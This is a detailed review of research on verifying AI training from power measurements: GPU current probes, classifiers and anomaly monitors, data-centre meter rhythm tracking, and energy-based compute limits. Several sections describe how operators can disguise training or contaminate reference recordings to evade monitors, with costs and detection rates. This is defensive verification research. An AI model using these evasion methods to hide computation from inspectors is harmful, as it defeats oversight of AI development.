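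The classifier uses two random forests in turn, like Rahman and Tajdari's. Gargiulo and Kulp first tested it on ordinary traces from models absent from the training data. It sorted 97% of the traces correctly into the three classes, whereas always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

Training was recognisable mainly by the weight update at the end of each step, which inference doesn't have. During the update, the chip reads the weights it is training, changes them slightly and writes them back. This takes little arithmetic but a lot of traffic to and from memory, so the arithmetic units are idle much of the time. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that this is why the current briefly fluctuates less, with more of the remaining fluctuation at low frequencies.

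The contrast may be less clear in a real service. For each model, the inference and training runs used the same batch size, so they differed only in the task. But the inference runs included only prompt reading, not token writing. Token writing also involves a lot of waiting for memory, so a server that alternates between reading prompts and writing tokens might have quiet periods too.

The classifier needed far fewer than ten million readings a second. When Gargiulo and Kulp thinned the traces to about 38,000 readings a second, 256 times fewer, accuracy fell only to 95%. Almost all the fluctuation was below 20,000 cycles a second, so the thinned traces kept most of it. The stages of training differed most below 200 cycles a second, which suggests that an even slower instrument could work. But the slowest rate they tested was about 38,000 times the once-a-second rate Rahman and Tajdari used,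 so the result is weak evidence about ordinary meters.

### What disguises cost and how often they worked

Gargiulo and Kulp then ran all 17 models under four broad kinds of disguise, which produced another 680 traces. To see how the classifier would handle an unfamiliar disguise, they trained it on three kinds and tested it on the fourth. All 17 models appeared in the training data for these tests, so only the disguise was new.

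| Disguise | Detection without any disguised examples | Detection after training on the other three | Training speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking up the weight update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Mixing training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Mixing LoRA with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

The detection ranges are 95% intervals across the 17 models, and the speed losses come from four of them.

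LoRA was the hardest to detect. It trains only a small set of added weights, so its update is short, and one short dip hardly changes features that describe the whole five seconds. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that searches each trace for a single deep dip with the low-frequency character of an update. This raised the detection rate for the LoRA disguise to at least 98%.

That figure is weaker evidence than the rest of the table, because they designed the rule after finding that this disguise often worked. An evader who knew about the rule would look for a way around it. They also chose the rule's cut-off so that it flagged no additional inference or non-AI traces. When they chose it using only some of those traces and tested it on the others, it raised the false-alarm rate by 0.6 percentage points in one version of the classifier and 2.5 in another.

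Losing 28% of its speed makes a training run take 1.4 times as long, and losing 69% makes it take more than three times as long. A company competing with others would probably find that too expensive, but a state might not if Scher and Thiergart are right that it could tolerate a doubling. The disguises that slowed training more weren't reliably better at avoiding detection. Breaking up the update cut one model's training speed by 56%, and the classifier still detected every trace.

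In Rahman and Tajdari's study, the disguise with the lowest detection rate (43%) also mixed LoRA with inference. Gargiulo and Kulp argue that a fast probe makes such disguises much harder. The faster probe probably helps, since a counter read once a second can easily miss a dip that lasts a fraction of a second. But the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because Rahman and Tajdari's evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier, and Gargiulo and Kulp don't report giving theirs that advantage.

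### A monitor that learns only the declared work

Kimpson tested the signature check on the same model of GPU with the same type of coil, recording 23.4 hours of current in 62 runs. The declared work was a small language model reading prompts, the same model writing tokens, and an idle GPU. Kimpson also recorded ordinary training, non-AI work and five kinds of disguised training. Two of these ran training alongside the declared inference on the same GPU, and the other three changed the timing of training or limited its power.

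The detector is an isolation forest, which randomly divides the feature values of the declared recordings until each five-second window stands alone. An unusual window takes fewer divisions to isolate than a typical one, which has many close neighbours, so the number of divisions gives a score for how unusual a window is. Kimpson then set a threshold so that 95% of the windows in separate recordings of declared work scored below it. The two sets of recordings together form the reference.

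The check used no examples of training, but it flagged at least 99.9% of the windows in every group of disguised runs.

For continuous monitoring, Kimpson moved the window forward one second at a time and raised an alarm when three of five successive windows exceeded the threshold. Kimpson tested the monitor on a day of recordings not used to build the detector, in which training alternated with token generation in stretches of five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all 188 hidden episodes that Kimpson scored, including 47 counted as detected because an alarm was already on when they began. The median delay for the other 141 was 3 seconds.

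The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for all but about half an hour of that time. It raised none during the half hour of token writing, though a test that short can't rule out a true rate of up to about six an hour. Even at one false alarm every 8.8 hours, 1,000 GPUs would produce about 2,700 a day, which would be a burden at a large site.

The gap between declared and hidden work was also narrow. The threshold was 0.629, and one disguised run had windows that scored as low as 0.658. Kimpson recalculated the threshold from random resamples of its recordings and got values between 0.545 and 0.641.

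### When the reference recordings are wrong

The signature check is only as good as its reference. Suppose the inspectors record token writing but forget to record the GPU while it is idle. When Kimpson tested this mistake, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time. Kimpson calls this a loud failure. The monitor is useless, but the inspectors can tell that something is wrong and add the missing recording.

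A similar mistake can make the monitor fail silently. If the inspectors leave the idle recording out of the data the forest learns from but include it in the data that sets the threshold, idle windows look very unusual and get high scores, which raises the threshold. In Kimpson's test the threshold rose from 0.57 to 0.79, above the scores of the hidden training. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms during token writing, so its output on that work was the same as a working monitor's.

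An operator could cause a silent failure on purpose by training a model while the inspectors record the reference. The forest might then learn to classify training as normal, or the training might raise the threshold. Kimpson simulated both by adding ordinary training to the reference. In each case the monitor began to miss hidden training, while alarms on declared work did not increase.

Computer security has a version of this problem. *PowerAlert* (Fawaz, Noureddine and Sanders, 2017) proposes a small external box that measures the current into a computer's processor while the computer runs a randomly generated checking program. An intruder who tampers with the check has to do extra computing, which should change the current. The box must first learn the machine's normal current, and Fawaz and colleagues assume that nobody has compromised the machine yet. They also warn that an intruder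 might fake a hardware fault to make the box learn again. A verifier can't assume that the machine is uncompromised at the start, because the operator under inspection controls it from the beginning. Kimpson compares this difficulty to one in nuclear warhead inspections that check each warhead against a template, where the hard part is showing that the template is genuine.

Inspectors can reduce the risk by witnessing the recordings and ensuring that the operator can't train during them. Kimpson's recordings were made honestly, so the study didn't test how well inspectors could do this. Doing it depends on the access to code that Scher and Thiergart describe, and they are concerned that the code inspectors see may not be the code that is running.

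The recordings should also span several days. In a rough test, a reference made from about four minutes of token writing on one day flagged 29% of the windows of the same work on other days, compared with 11% in the rest of its own run. The main reference, made from several sessions, flagged only 5 of 850 windows of token writing recorded over five days, and each was the first window of a run.

Inspectors can also test the monitor with work that they know to be training. This would have exposed the mistake with the idle recording immediately, because the faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training, while the working one flagged all of it. But testing with ordinary training isn't enough. After a little training had contaminated the threshold, the monitor still flagged nearly all ordinary training but missed one disguised run completely. So although the signature check doesn't learn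 from examples of hidden training, inspectors need to test it with examples that resemble the disguises an operator might use.

### An alarm means undeclared work

The signature check can't identify the undeclared work. When Kimpson ran non-AI work that was missing from the reference, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. This work scored about the same as training, so a higher score didn't make training more likely.

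An alarm doesn't show that anyone has trained a model, either. Kimpson included a training run that discarded every update, so the model never improved. The check still flagged every window of that run, as it flagged real training.

These alarms would still be useful if an agreement required operators to declare everything they ran, because any undeclared work would then be a breach. But Kimpson treats an alarm as a reason to investigate rather than as proof, since the operator may have made an honest mistake or had a legitimate reason to change the work. Baker and colleagues list stronger measures for cases that questions and a closer look don't settle. Inspectors could examine the operator's code directly or, in extreme cases, demand that some or all of the operator's AI clusters shut down during the investigation. The economic cost of a shutdown would be hard to justify with only an alarm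 that a physics simulation could have triggered.

### The two approaches on the same recordings

Kimpson also trained a classifier on labelled recordings from the monitored GPU, and it did nearly as well as the signature check. It detected all 188 hidden episodes and, unlike the signature check, raised no alarms during undeclared non-AI work. However, it raised three false alarms in the half hour of token writing, and in one disguised run it flagged only 76% of the windows. Training on the monitored GPU favoured the classifier, because a verifier using the default approach would have to train it on other chips.

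To test a classifier developed elsewhere, Kimpson rebuilt two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier from their published traces. Kimpson fitted one version to the ordinary traces only and the other to both the ordinary and the disguised traces. The table shows the share of windows in Kimpson's recordings that each version labelled as training.

| Work in the recording | Version without disguised examples | Version with disguised examples |
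|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 100% |
| Writing tokens | 0% | 0% |
| Reading prompts | 2.4% | 100% |
| Three disguised runs in which training and inference shared the GPU | 100% in two runs, 0% in the third | 100% in all three |

After learning from examples of disguised training, the classifier caught the third run, but it also mistook all the declared prompt reading for training. This is surprising, because Gargiulo and Kulp's inference examples had all been prompt reading. The mistake may have occurred because some of their disguises mixed training with prompt reading. A classifier that learns to flag the mixture may also flag prompt reading alone when the model and measuring equipment differ slightly from those in the examples.

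For the rebuilt versions, Kimpson took about 200,000 readings a second instead of ten million and used 25 features instead of 30. On Gargiulo and Kulp's traces, the rebuilt classifier reached 91% accuracy, compared with 97% for the original. But a verifier would often face differences like these, and probably larger ones, since the GPU model and coil type were the same here. An inspector could not have determined from the original data which version to trust.

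### From one GPU to a data centre

Each study used a single GPU. Kimpson's language model had only 168 million parameters, and the models Gargiulo and Kulp ran had 24 to 125 times as many. Larger models can take longer per training step. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that every training trace contained at least one complete weight update, and Kimpson's detection rates for single windows exclude windows without a complete training step. Scher and Thiergart estimate that Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters took 6.2 seconds per training step, so a five-second recording of such a run might contain no update. A verifier could record for longer, but neither study tested this on a large model.

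Training spread over many GPUs might be easier to recognise, as it was in Rahman and Tajdari's tests, but neither coil study measured it.

A signature check would also be harder to use on a busy commercial service than on Kimpson's single model, because the reference has to include every kind of declared work and an operator may serve many models under changing demand. Kimpson didn't test how the reference would grow. A reference that covers more varied work would probably have to accept a wider range of behaviour as normal, leaving more room for hidden training.

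Kimpson's perfect score on 188 episodes doesn't cover the hardest known disguise to detect, LoRA mixed with inference, which had the lowest detection rates in the other two studies. *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload* recommends fast sensors that belong to the auditor, but neither study tested one against an operator who uses knowledge of the detector to adapt the disguise.

At Kimpson's sampling rate, one coil produces about 35 gigabytes of readings a day, so covering every chip at a site with 10,000 GPUs would produce about 345 terabytes a day. Software beside each coil could reduce the readings to a few features and discard the rest, but the site would still need 10,000 coils. Kimpson didn't test whether the signature check would work with one meter shared by many GPUs.

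## Detecting AI training at a data centre's power meter

One meter on a data centre's main supply would be much easier to install and guard than 10,000 coils, but it would measure only the combined power of every machine in the building. In October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues tested whether such a meter could reveal a large training run at a site whose operator had declared mainly inference. They had no recordings from a real facility, so they simulated the power use of both kinds of site and the readings a meter would take. Their detector searches only for the rhythm of training steps, regardless of how much power the site uses.

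### How training puts a line in the spectrum

The simulated training runs come from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, in which Ko and Zhu asked whether AI data centres could set off oscillations across the grid. In their model, each training step alternates between high-power computing and low-power communication, and step i lasts

Tᵢ = 1 / [f₀ × (1 + ξᵢ)] seconds,

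where f₀ is the run's cadence and ξᵢ is a random variation, typically about 10%, that differs from step to step. The cadence is between 0.5 and 1.5 hertz (Hz, or cycles a second). Ko and Zhu chose this range because grid monitoring had linked AI data centres to oscillations near 1 Hz.

All the chips in the run change phase together, so most of the fluctuation in their total power is at the cadence and its multiples. In the spectrum this appears as a narrow peak, or line. The random variation between steps widens the line to about 0.063 Hz at a cadence of 1 Hz, whereas a five-minute trace can separate frequencies as little as 0.0033 Hz apart. A test for power at a single frequency would therefore miss most of it.

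Real runs also speed up and slow down over longer periods. An overheating chip or a congested network link can slow the whole run by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. Kimpson and colleagues therefore added a slow drift to the cadence, which moves the line up and down the spectrum.

Kimpson and colleagues also had to build their own model of inference, because Ko and Zhu had left it out, assuming that inference is intermittent and runs on separate, low-power equipment. On a busy server, some requests finish and others join at every step, so the steps have no common rhythm. The model represents this as random noise spread between 0.1 and 4 Hz, with short pulses when new prompts arrive. Kimpson and colleagues deliberately made the noise large. In the range of frequencies that the detector searches, simulated inference fluctuates more than training does, so a detector that measured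 only the size of the fluctuations would pick the wrong site. But the peaks in inference stand out from their surroundings only about a tenth as much as those in training.

In *On the Stability of Power Systems with AI Data Centers*, Shenoy, Ajeyemi and colleagues (2026) also treat training as a fixed sequence of phases and inference as a response to random requests, but they too assume this pattern instead of measuring it at a facility.

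A data centre rarely runs only one job. In the simulated training site, one large run accounts for 90% of the AI load's peak power, four smaller training runs share 5%, and four fine-tuning runs share the other 5%. Ko and Zhu describe these shares as an educated estimate. The comparison site has the same small jobs but runs inference instead of the large training run, so its spectrum also contains faint lines.

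### Following a line that moves

The detector first cuts a five-minute trace into 36 frames of 16 seconds, each starting eight seconds after the last. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies 1/16 Hz, or 0.0625 Hz, apart, which gives 23 frequencies in the searched band of 0.3 to 1.7 Hz. For each frequency in each frame, the detector calculates the contrast

L = ln(power at this frequency / median power in the band during this frame).

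A contrast of 0 means the power is typical for the frame, and a contrast of 3 means it is about 20 times that. The detector compares each frame only with itself, so a slow rise in the site's total power doesn't look like a line.

Next, the detector looks for a path through the frames, choosing one frequency in each. A good path has high contrast throughout and doesn't jump around. Its score is

V = (1/N) × [(L₁ + L₂ + … + L_N) − λ × (d₂ + d₃ + … + d_N)],

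where N is the number of frames, L₁ is the contrast at the path's frequency in the first frame, and d₂ is the number of frequency steps the path moves between the first frame and the second. The penalty λ is 1, so each step of 0.0625 Hz costs one unit of contrast. The detector reports the highest score that any path achieves.

A small made-up grid with four frames and four of the 23 frequencies shows how this works:

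| Frequency | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0625 Hz | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.4 | **2.9** |
| 1.0000 Hz | 0.2 | **2.8** | **3.1** | 0.5 |
| 0.9375 Hz | **3.0** | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| 0.8750 Hz | −0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The path through the bold cells collects 3.0 + 2.8 + 3.1 + 2.9 = 11.8 and moves two steps, so it scores (11.8 − 2) / 4 = 2.45. A path that stays at 1 Hz scores only 6.6 / 4 = 1.65 because it loses the line whenever the line moves, and a test for a fixed frequency has the same problem.

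If the same four high values were scattered across the band, at 0.5, 1.375, 0.6875 and 1.1875 Hz, a path through all four would take 33 steps and have a negative score. The best path would stay near one of them and score around 0.8 if the other contrasts were close to zero. Inference produces scattered peaks like these. In one simulated inference trace, the best path scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

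The detector can find the best of about 10⁴⁹ possible paths through 23 frequencies and 36 frames without trying them all. For each frequency in a frame, it keeps only the best path that ends there, because a worse path to the same point stays worse whatever frequencies follow. This is the Viterbi algorithm, a standard way to find the most likely sequence of states in a hidden Markov model. The hidden state here is the cadence, whereas in household metering it was which appliances were on. Kimpson and colleagues took the method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches, which also look in noise for a faint tone whose frequency drifts.

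### Detection rates in the simulation

Kimpson and colleagues set the detection threshold so that 1% of traces from sites that were not training AI exceeded it. With no drift, the tracker detected every training trace, and a simpler test for a peak at a fixed frequency detected 98%. The simpler test's detection rate fell to 59% when the cadence typically strayed by 0.1 Hz, and to 23% at 0.4 Hz. The tracker still detected every training trace at 0.4 Hz, and 96% at 1.5 Hz, a drift larger than most of the cadences.

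They also compared the detector with an approximation of the best possible test, which was given the average spectrum of each simulated site. That test detected training in every trace that contained it, so a better detector could add at most four percentage points to the detection rate when the operator isn't hiding anything. However, each rate comes from 200 traces with training and 200 without, so a 1% false-alarm rate means that two of the traces without training exceeded the threshold. The threshold is therefore less precise than it appears from the detection rates.

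The threshold also depends on how closely the simulated inference resembles real inference. If a real service had stronger peaks, the same threshold would produce more false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues suggest setting the threshold from a site's own traces, but the verifier would need to know that nobody was training a large model when the meter recorded them.

### How fast the meter must be

The tracker needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. One-second averages would remove a 1 Hz rhythm, which is in the middle of the band the tracker searches. Half-second averages keep 30% of a power swing even at 1.5 Hz, the fastest rhythm in the model. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the tracker detected 94% of training traces with half-second averages but only 32% with one-second averages.

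Recording a 1.7 Hz rhythm accurately takes more than 3.4 readings a second, but the tracker still detected nearly every run with two. At that rate, a 1.3 Hz rhythm appears in the trace as a false rhythm of 0.7 Hz. The false rhythm works as well as the true one because the tracker only requires a line that moves slowly within the searched band. With one reading a second, the false rhythm can fall below the band, and detection drops to 33%. Many meters filter out fast changes before sampling to prevent false rhythms, and a meter with a sharp filter of this kind would need about 3.4 readings a second.

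Detection also depends on whether the equipment between the chips and the meter preserves the rhythm in power use. In the simulations, halving the power swing at frequencies near that rhythm lowered the detection rate by at most two percentage points, but removing 90 to 100% of the swing near the middle of the frequency band lowered the rate to between 45 and 63%. The simulations didn't include energy storage, which could flatten the power trace completely.

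Ordinary utility telemetry is too slow to detect training. In *Non-Conforming Load Pattern Analysis*, Ghosh, Luthra and colleagues (2026) used control-room data from 46 transformers in Northern Virginia. The readings arrived about every four seconds, an eighth of the minimum rate. They used hourly averages over two days to separate data centres from homes and shops, and found two or three groups among the data centres. They interpreted these groups as different kinds of data-centre business, such as large cloud sites and shared facilities, but note that precise classification isn't possible when one transformer supplies several customers.

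*Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* extracts more information from such readings by looking for power changes that occur at several substations at once. On a simulated grid with three AI data centres, the method separated periods of synchronised activity from normal ones and identified the substations involved. The method could help a grid operator plan reserves, but it doesn't follow the steps of a training run.

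Many grids already have a faster instrument, the phasor measurement unit (PMU), which records voltage and current with precise time stamps. Utilities have installed PMUs widely to detect oscillations between about 0.1 and 2 Hz, according to NASPI, the North American forum on these sensors. That range includes the tracker's whole search band. A typical PMU reports 30 times a second and belongs to the utility, so a government might be able to monitor some large sites without installing anything, although a PMU at a substation may also measure other customers' loads.

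### Eight ways to hide the rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues then simulated an operator who knows the detector, its threshold and the type of meter. This satisfies much of the demand in *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload*, which argued that verifiers should assume such knowledge. The operator tried eight kinds of disguise, one at a time and at several strengths:

| Kind of disguise | Lowest share of five-minute windows detected | Cost of the most effective version |
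|---|---|---|
| Irregular step timing (three disguises) | 76% | 159% more time |
| Varying the work in each step | 27% | No lost speed, but 93% more computing |
| Moving the cadence within the searched band | 100% | None was effective |
| Reshaping the power changes within a step (two disguises) | 100% | None was effective |
| Mixing the run with other jobs | 100% | None was effective |

The fixed-frequency tests did much worse, missing a large share of windows under seven of the eight disguises. Varying the work hid 88% of windows from them without slowing the run.

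The perfect score against mixing is less impressive than it looks, because the tracker may sometimes have found a line from another job instead of the main run. As the main run's share of the power shrank, the share from other training and fine-tuning jobs grew, and those jobs produce their own lines. In a separate test where unrelated work made up half the load, three other detection rules that used more features of the trace still caught every training run. Neither test included a small training run beside a much larger inference service, which may be how an operator would try to hide training.

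Varying the work costs no speed, but it makes the model learn less from the same data, because larger batches of examples bring diminishing returns. Kimpson and colleagues use a standard formula for the progress made in one step, as a share of what an unlimited batch would achieve:

progress = B / (B + B_noise),

where B is the batch size and B_noise measures how much the corrections from different examples disagree. A batch of size B_noise achieves half the maximum progress. One ten times as large achieves 91%, so ten times the computing buys less than twice the progress. Steps of very uneven size therefore waste computing.

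To measure how much extra computing the disguise needs, they trained a small language model of 30 million parameters with two versions of it. The first hid 55% of windows and needed 267% more computing to train the model as well as an undisguised run. The second hid 73% and needed 93% more, or 81% more after they retuned the training settings for it. Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises for a single GPU cut training speed by 28 to 69%, so training took 39 to 223% longer, a roughly similar overhead.

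The figures could be quite different for a frontier model. The formula predicted an overhead of 163% for the first version, well below the measured 267%. Its predictions ranged from 53% to 184% for other values of B_noise. Even if the 93% figure is right, it is close to the doubling that Scher and Thiergart think a determined government might accept.

Kimpson and colleagues made their detector a little more sensitive by adding up the evidence from all possible paths instead of using only the best one. Detection rose from 45% to 61% for the first version and from 28% to 36% for the second.

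### Combining a day of readings

A training run lasts for days or months, which gives a verifier many chances to detect it but also many chances to raise a false alarm. With 288 five-minute windows in a day and a false-alarm rate of 1% per window, a rule that acted on any alarm would flag about 94% of innocent sites every day.

Kimpson and colleagues instead keep a running total of the evidence. They compare each window with 5,000 simulated windows from innocent sites and calculate

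p = (1 + number of innocent windows that scored at least as high) / 5,001.

The verifier converts p into a multiplier, 1 / (2√p), and keeps a running total that starts at 1 and is multiplied by this number after every window. A window in the middle of the innocent range (p = 0.5) multiplies the total by 0.71, and one at the edge of the top 1% multiplies it by 5. A window that exceeds all 5,000 multiplies it by about 35. The verifier raises an alarm when the total passes 1,000, so two such windows, or ten minutes of readings, are enough.

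The test works like a fair bet. At an innocent site, every value of p is equally likely, and the multiplier then averages exactly 1. A gambler who starts with £1 and plays only fair games has at most a one in 1,000 chance of ever reaching £1,000. Similarly, an innocent site has at most a 0.1% chance of ever triggering an alarm, and the verifier can stop or continue at any time without raising that limit. In 2,000 simulated days at innocent sites, the test raised three false alarms, which is consistent with the limit. A verifier watching 990 innocent sites would expect one or two false alarms, compared with about 30 in the earlier example.

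The test caught 68% of training runs that used the first version of the disguise within an hour and all of them within six hours. For the second version, it caught 44% within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day.

Most of the other 13% would never be caught, because the chance of detection in each window depends strongly on the run's cadence, which stayed the same all day. For some runs, that chance was hardly above the false-alarm rate. If every window had an independent 27% chance of detection, almost every run would be caught within a day. The running total tends to shrink by about 18% a window at an innocent site, and for 25 of the 200 runs it didn't grow on average either. The 87% figure is an average over randomly chosen cadences. An operator who knew the detector might be able to choose one that is harder to detect, so the chance of catching them could be lower.

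The guarantee against false alarms fails if an innocent site's errors aren't independent. Kimpson and colleagues warn that a real site might have a background rhythm lasting weeks, which could push the total past 1,000 within minutes.

### Other loads with a rhythm

Some equipment produces such rhythms even when it isn't training AI. On a single A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured a fluctuation at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz that came from the chip's own power management and appeared whenever its load varied. This should matter less in a large cluster, because the chips' controllers aren't synchronised and their fluctuations mostly cancel out.

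Inference can also produce regular power swings. Some services use separate servers just to read prompts, and some companies run large batches of questions through a model to evaluate it. In both cases the chips may repeat similar calculations at a steady rate. Wang and colleagues' inference tests also produced regular swings, about one per answer. If answers took more than about three seconds, the main frequency of these swings would be below the searched band, but multiples of that frequency might fall within it.

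Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that don't train a model:

- training that discards every update
- calculating corrections without applying them
- a non-AI program with a similar cycle
- a power controller
- inference with requests that arrive in regular waves

They tested these loads on three detection rules that combined several features of the trace. Each rule had separated ordinary training from ordinary inference perfectly, but all three labelled each of the five loads as training at least 97% of the time. The simulation partly guaranteed this result, because its trace for discarded updates was a training trace. The result shows that a better classifier wouldn't solve the problem, but it doesn't show how often real sites run loads like these.

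At least one real site had a similar rhythm without AI training. In *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift*, Mishra, Delaree and colleagues (2026) show the voltage at a data centre in the area served by Dominion, the Virginia utility. The voltage spectrum has lines at 1 Hz and its multiples, which they attribute to regular dips in the voltage. They don't show the site's power, so we can't be certain it would have triggered the tracker, but a verifier would need to rule out such a cause.

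Physicists who search for gravitational waves keep a list of the lines that their own instruments produce, and they discard any signal that matches one. A verifier could do the same for each site. But making the list requires access to the operator's hardware, and an operator could hide a training run by matching its frequency to one on the list. The list also wouldn't help at a site where the operator is allowed to fine-tune models or train small ones, because the tracker would find lines from that work too, and you can't tell from a line alone how much computing produced it.

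### What measured traces show

Measurements from real facilities are scarce. In a question-and-answer session published by NASPI (2026), attendees said very few public load profiles come from data centres rather than test rigs. Ko and Zhu could compare their model with public traces only by eye, although researchers at Amazon's cloud business and Meta told them the model matched their experience.

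The best available evidence is the long Dominion record mentioned at the start, of a 100-megawatt AI training load. Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, analysed the load's power swings, which engineers had noticed after a nearby power line failed. In the later paper on the same load, Mishra and colleagues show spectral lines in the current at 0.4 and 0.8 Hz. This supports the central assumption of the simulations, because the rhythm of a real training load was still clear in a grid sensor's measurements after passing through the power supplies and transformers.

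However, the frequency of 0.4 Hz is lower than the model predicts. It is inside the band that the tracker searches but below the 0.5 to 1.5 Hz that Ko and Zhu assumed for training. It is also within the range that Kimpson and colleagues measured for the A100's power management, so a verifier who had listed that range as harmless would have discarded the strongest sign of training at this site.

The real spectrum also changed more than the simulated one. Some patterns lasted for days and came back weeks later, and on 22 July both lines disappeared. Mishra and colleagues say that AI clusters routinely change their scheduling and training set-up. The site may therefore have kept training at a different rhythm, or it may have stopped. One three-hour period contained five bursts of faster activity, at 1 to 7 Hz. Their program found the start and end of each burst by looking for sudden changes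 in the spectrum, and it marked no changes within the quiet periods between bursts. A verifier could use such a program to notice when a site switches jobs, but not to identify the jobs.

Nobody has published a test of the tracker on these recordings. Even a perfect result would cover only one site, which was already known to be used for training. To measure the false-alarm rate, researchers would need similar recordings from large inference services, and neither Dominion paper includes any.

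The largest training runs may also be too slow for the tracker Kimpson and colleagues designed, which searches a band starting at 0.3 Hz. NASPI puts the usual frequency of training steps at 0.1 to 1 Hz, and Scher and Thiergart estimate 6.2 seconds per step for the largest Llama 3.1 model, or 0.16 Hz. The tracker might still find a multiple of that frequency, since the second line at Dominion's site was a multiple of the first, but the simulations didn't include such slow runs.

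Kimpson and colleagues treat runs outside the band as out of scope. They argue that an operator who slowed the cadence on purpose would need larger batches and would eventually lose learning efficiency. These drawbacks wouldn't deter an operator whose run was already slow because the model was large. The verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer frames, but the tracker would then be slower to follow a drifting line. At 0.3 Hz, a 16-second frame contains about five steps, and at 0.16 Hz a frame would have to last about 30 seconds to contain as many.

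A faster signal might help detect slow runs. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes additional fluctuations at 5 to 30 Hz within the high-power phase of a training step. Detecting them would require a better meter than the minimum. Even PMUs measure fast oscillations less accurately than slow ones, according to *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (2026), a report from the US national laboratory PNNL.

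## What a power reading cannot say about the amount and purpose of computation

Some rules on AI depend on how much computing a training run uses. A US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, where an operation is a single multiplication or addition. To check such a rule, a verifier has to count operations. Detecting the rhythm of training in a data centre's power readings doesn't help much, because a small run can be as regular as a large one.

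Kimpson and colleagues, who built the rhythm tracker, studied the counting problem in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (October 2026, revised in November). They asked how much undeclared computing an operator could do on one GPU before the GPU's total energy use looked suspicious.

### The energy cost of an operation

Their calculation starts from

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead.

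Overhead is the power a machine draws whether or not it is calculating, such as power lost to leakage in the chip or used for cooling. Engineers measure the energy per operation in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. A trillion operations a second at 1 pJ each take 1 watt.

Suppose one GPU does 100 trillion operations a second at 2.2 pJ each, and another does 200 trillion at 1.1 pJ each. Both use 220 watts for calculation. With 80 watts of overhead, both draw 300 watts, although the second does twice as many operations. A more accurate meter wouldn't help distinguish them, because their power is the same. If you know exactly what a chip is doing, you can work out its power, but many different workloads can produce the same power trace.

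The cost of an operation varies because a chip uses energy mainly when its circuits switch between 0 and 1. Kimpson and colleagues derive

energy per operation = α × (C / N) × V²,

where C is the capacitance of the circuits (how much charge they hold per volt), α is the share of it that switches in each clock cycle, N is the number of operations the chip completes per cycle, and V is the supply voltage. Clock speed doesn't appear, because doubling it doubles both the switching power and the number of operations. But a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, so it still makes each operation more expensive.

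To find out how much energy use can vary, researchers ran matrix multiplications of about 17 billion operations each on an A100 GPU. They tested all 60 combinations of five number formats, six kinds of data and two ways of using memory.

| What changes | Range | Effect on energy per operation |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 8-bit integers to 32-bit numbers | 13.5 times |
| Data values | All zeros to numbers whose bits change constantly | 1.88 times |
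| Memory locality | Data kept on the chip or fetched from main memory | 1.04 times |
| Supply voltage | About 10% either side of normal | About 1.5 times (estimated) |

The most efficient combination used 0.79 pJ per operation and the least efficient used 19.5 pJ, about 25 times as much. Number format matters most because circuits for shorter numbers are smaller and the chip can do more of these operations at once. Memory locality had little effect in this test because a large matrix multiplication uses each number many times after fetching it. Kimpson and colleagues expect it to matter much more when the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory, as it does when generating tokens. They couldn't measure the effect of voltage because the computing centre didn't let them control the clock. They estimated a factor of about 1.5, or (1.1 / 0.9)², because voltage on typical chips varies by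 about 10% in each direction.

The effect of data values may be the most surprising, since the chip does the same multiplications whatever the numbers are. Two earlier studies also found this effect. Gregersen, Patel and Choukse (2024), in *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, multiplied matrices of a fixed size on an A100 and changed only the values in them. The running time stayed the same to within microseconds, but power changed by almost 40%. Multiplying matrices with many zeros, sorted values or similar bits used less power. The trends were the same on an older V100 and a newer H100. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) reports differences of up to 67% on an A100, using 64-bit numbers.

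In both studies, bit flips are the suspected cause. A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers and adds a third takes in 192 bits, and each bit that flips from one operation to the next uses energy. If every number is zero, none of the input bits flip.

Power can still be a good guide to the amount of work when nobody is trying to mislead the person reading the meter. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) fitted a straight line between a GPU's power and the share of its arithmetic capacity that a training run used. Its power predictions were off by about 10% on average for each GPU. With a separate line for each number format and batch size, the error fell to about 1%, though this slightly understates the error to expect on new data because the lines were tested on the same measurements used to fit them. The improvement shows that accuracy depends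 heavily on knowing the format and batch size, which a verifier may have to learn from the operator.

### How much work an operator could hide

Kimpson and colleagues assume that the verifier has a perfect meter and that the operator did the declared work in the declared 16-bit format. A meter can't confirm the work or the format, so the verifier would need another method, such as re-running parts of the work.

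Even then, the verifier doesn't know how much energy the declared work should have used. An honest operator might have had expensive data and high overhead, so the verifier can't object to any total up to that level. A dishonest operator could do the declared work as cheaply as possible, keep overhead low, and spend the difference on hidden work. This gives an energy limit:

hidden operations ≤ [(highest cost − lowest cost) × declared operations + range of overhead energy] / cost of a hidden operation.

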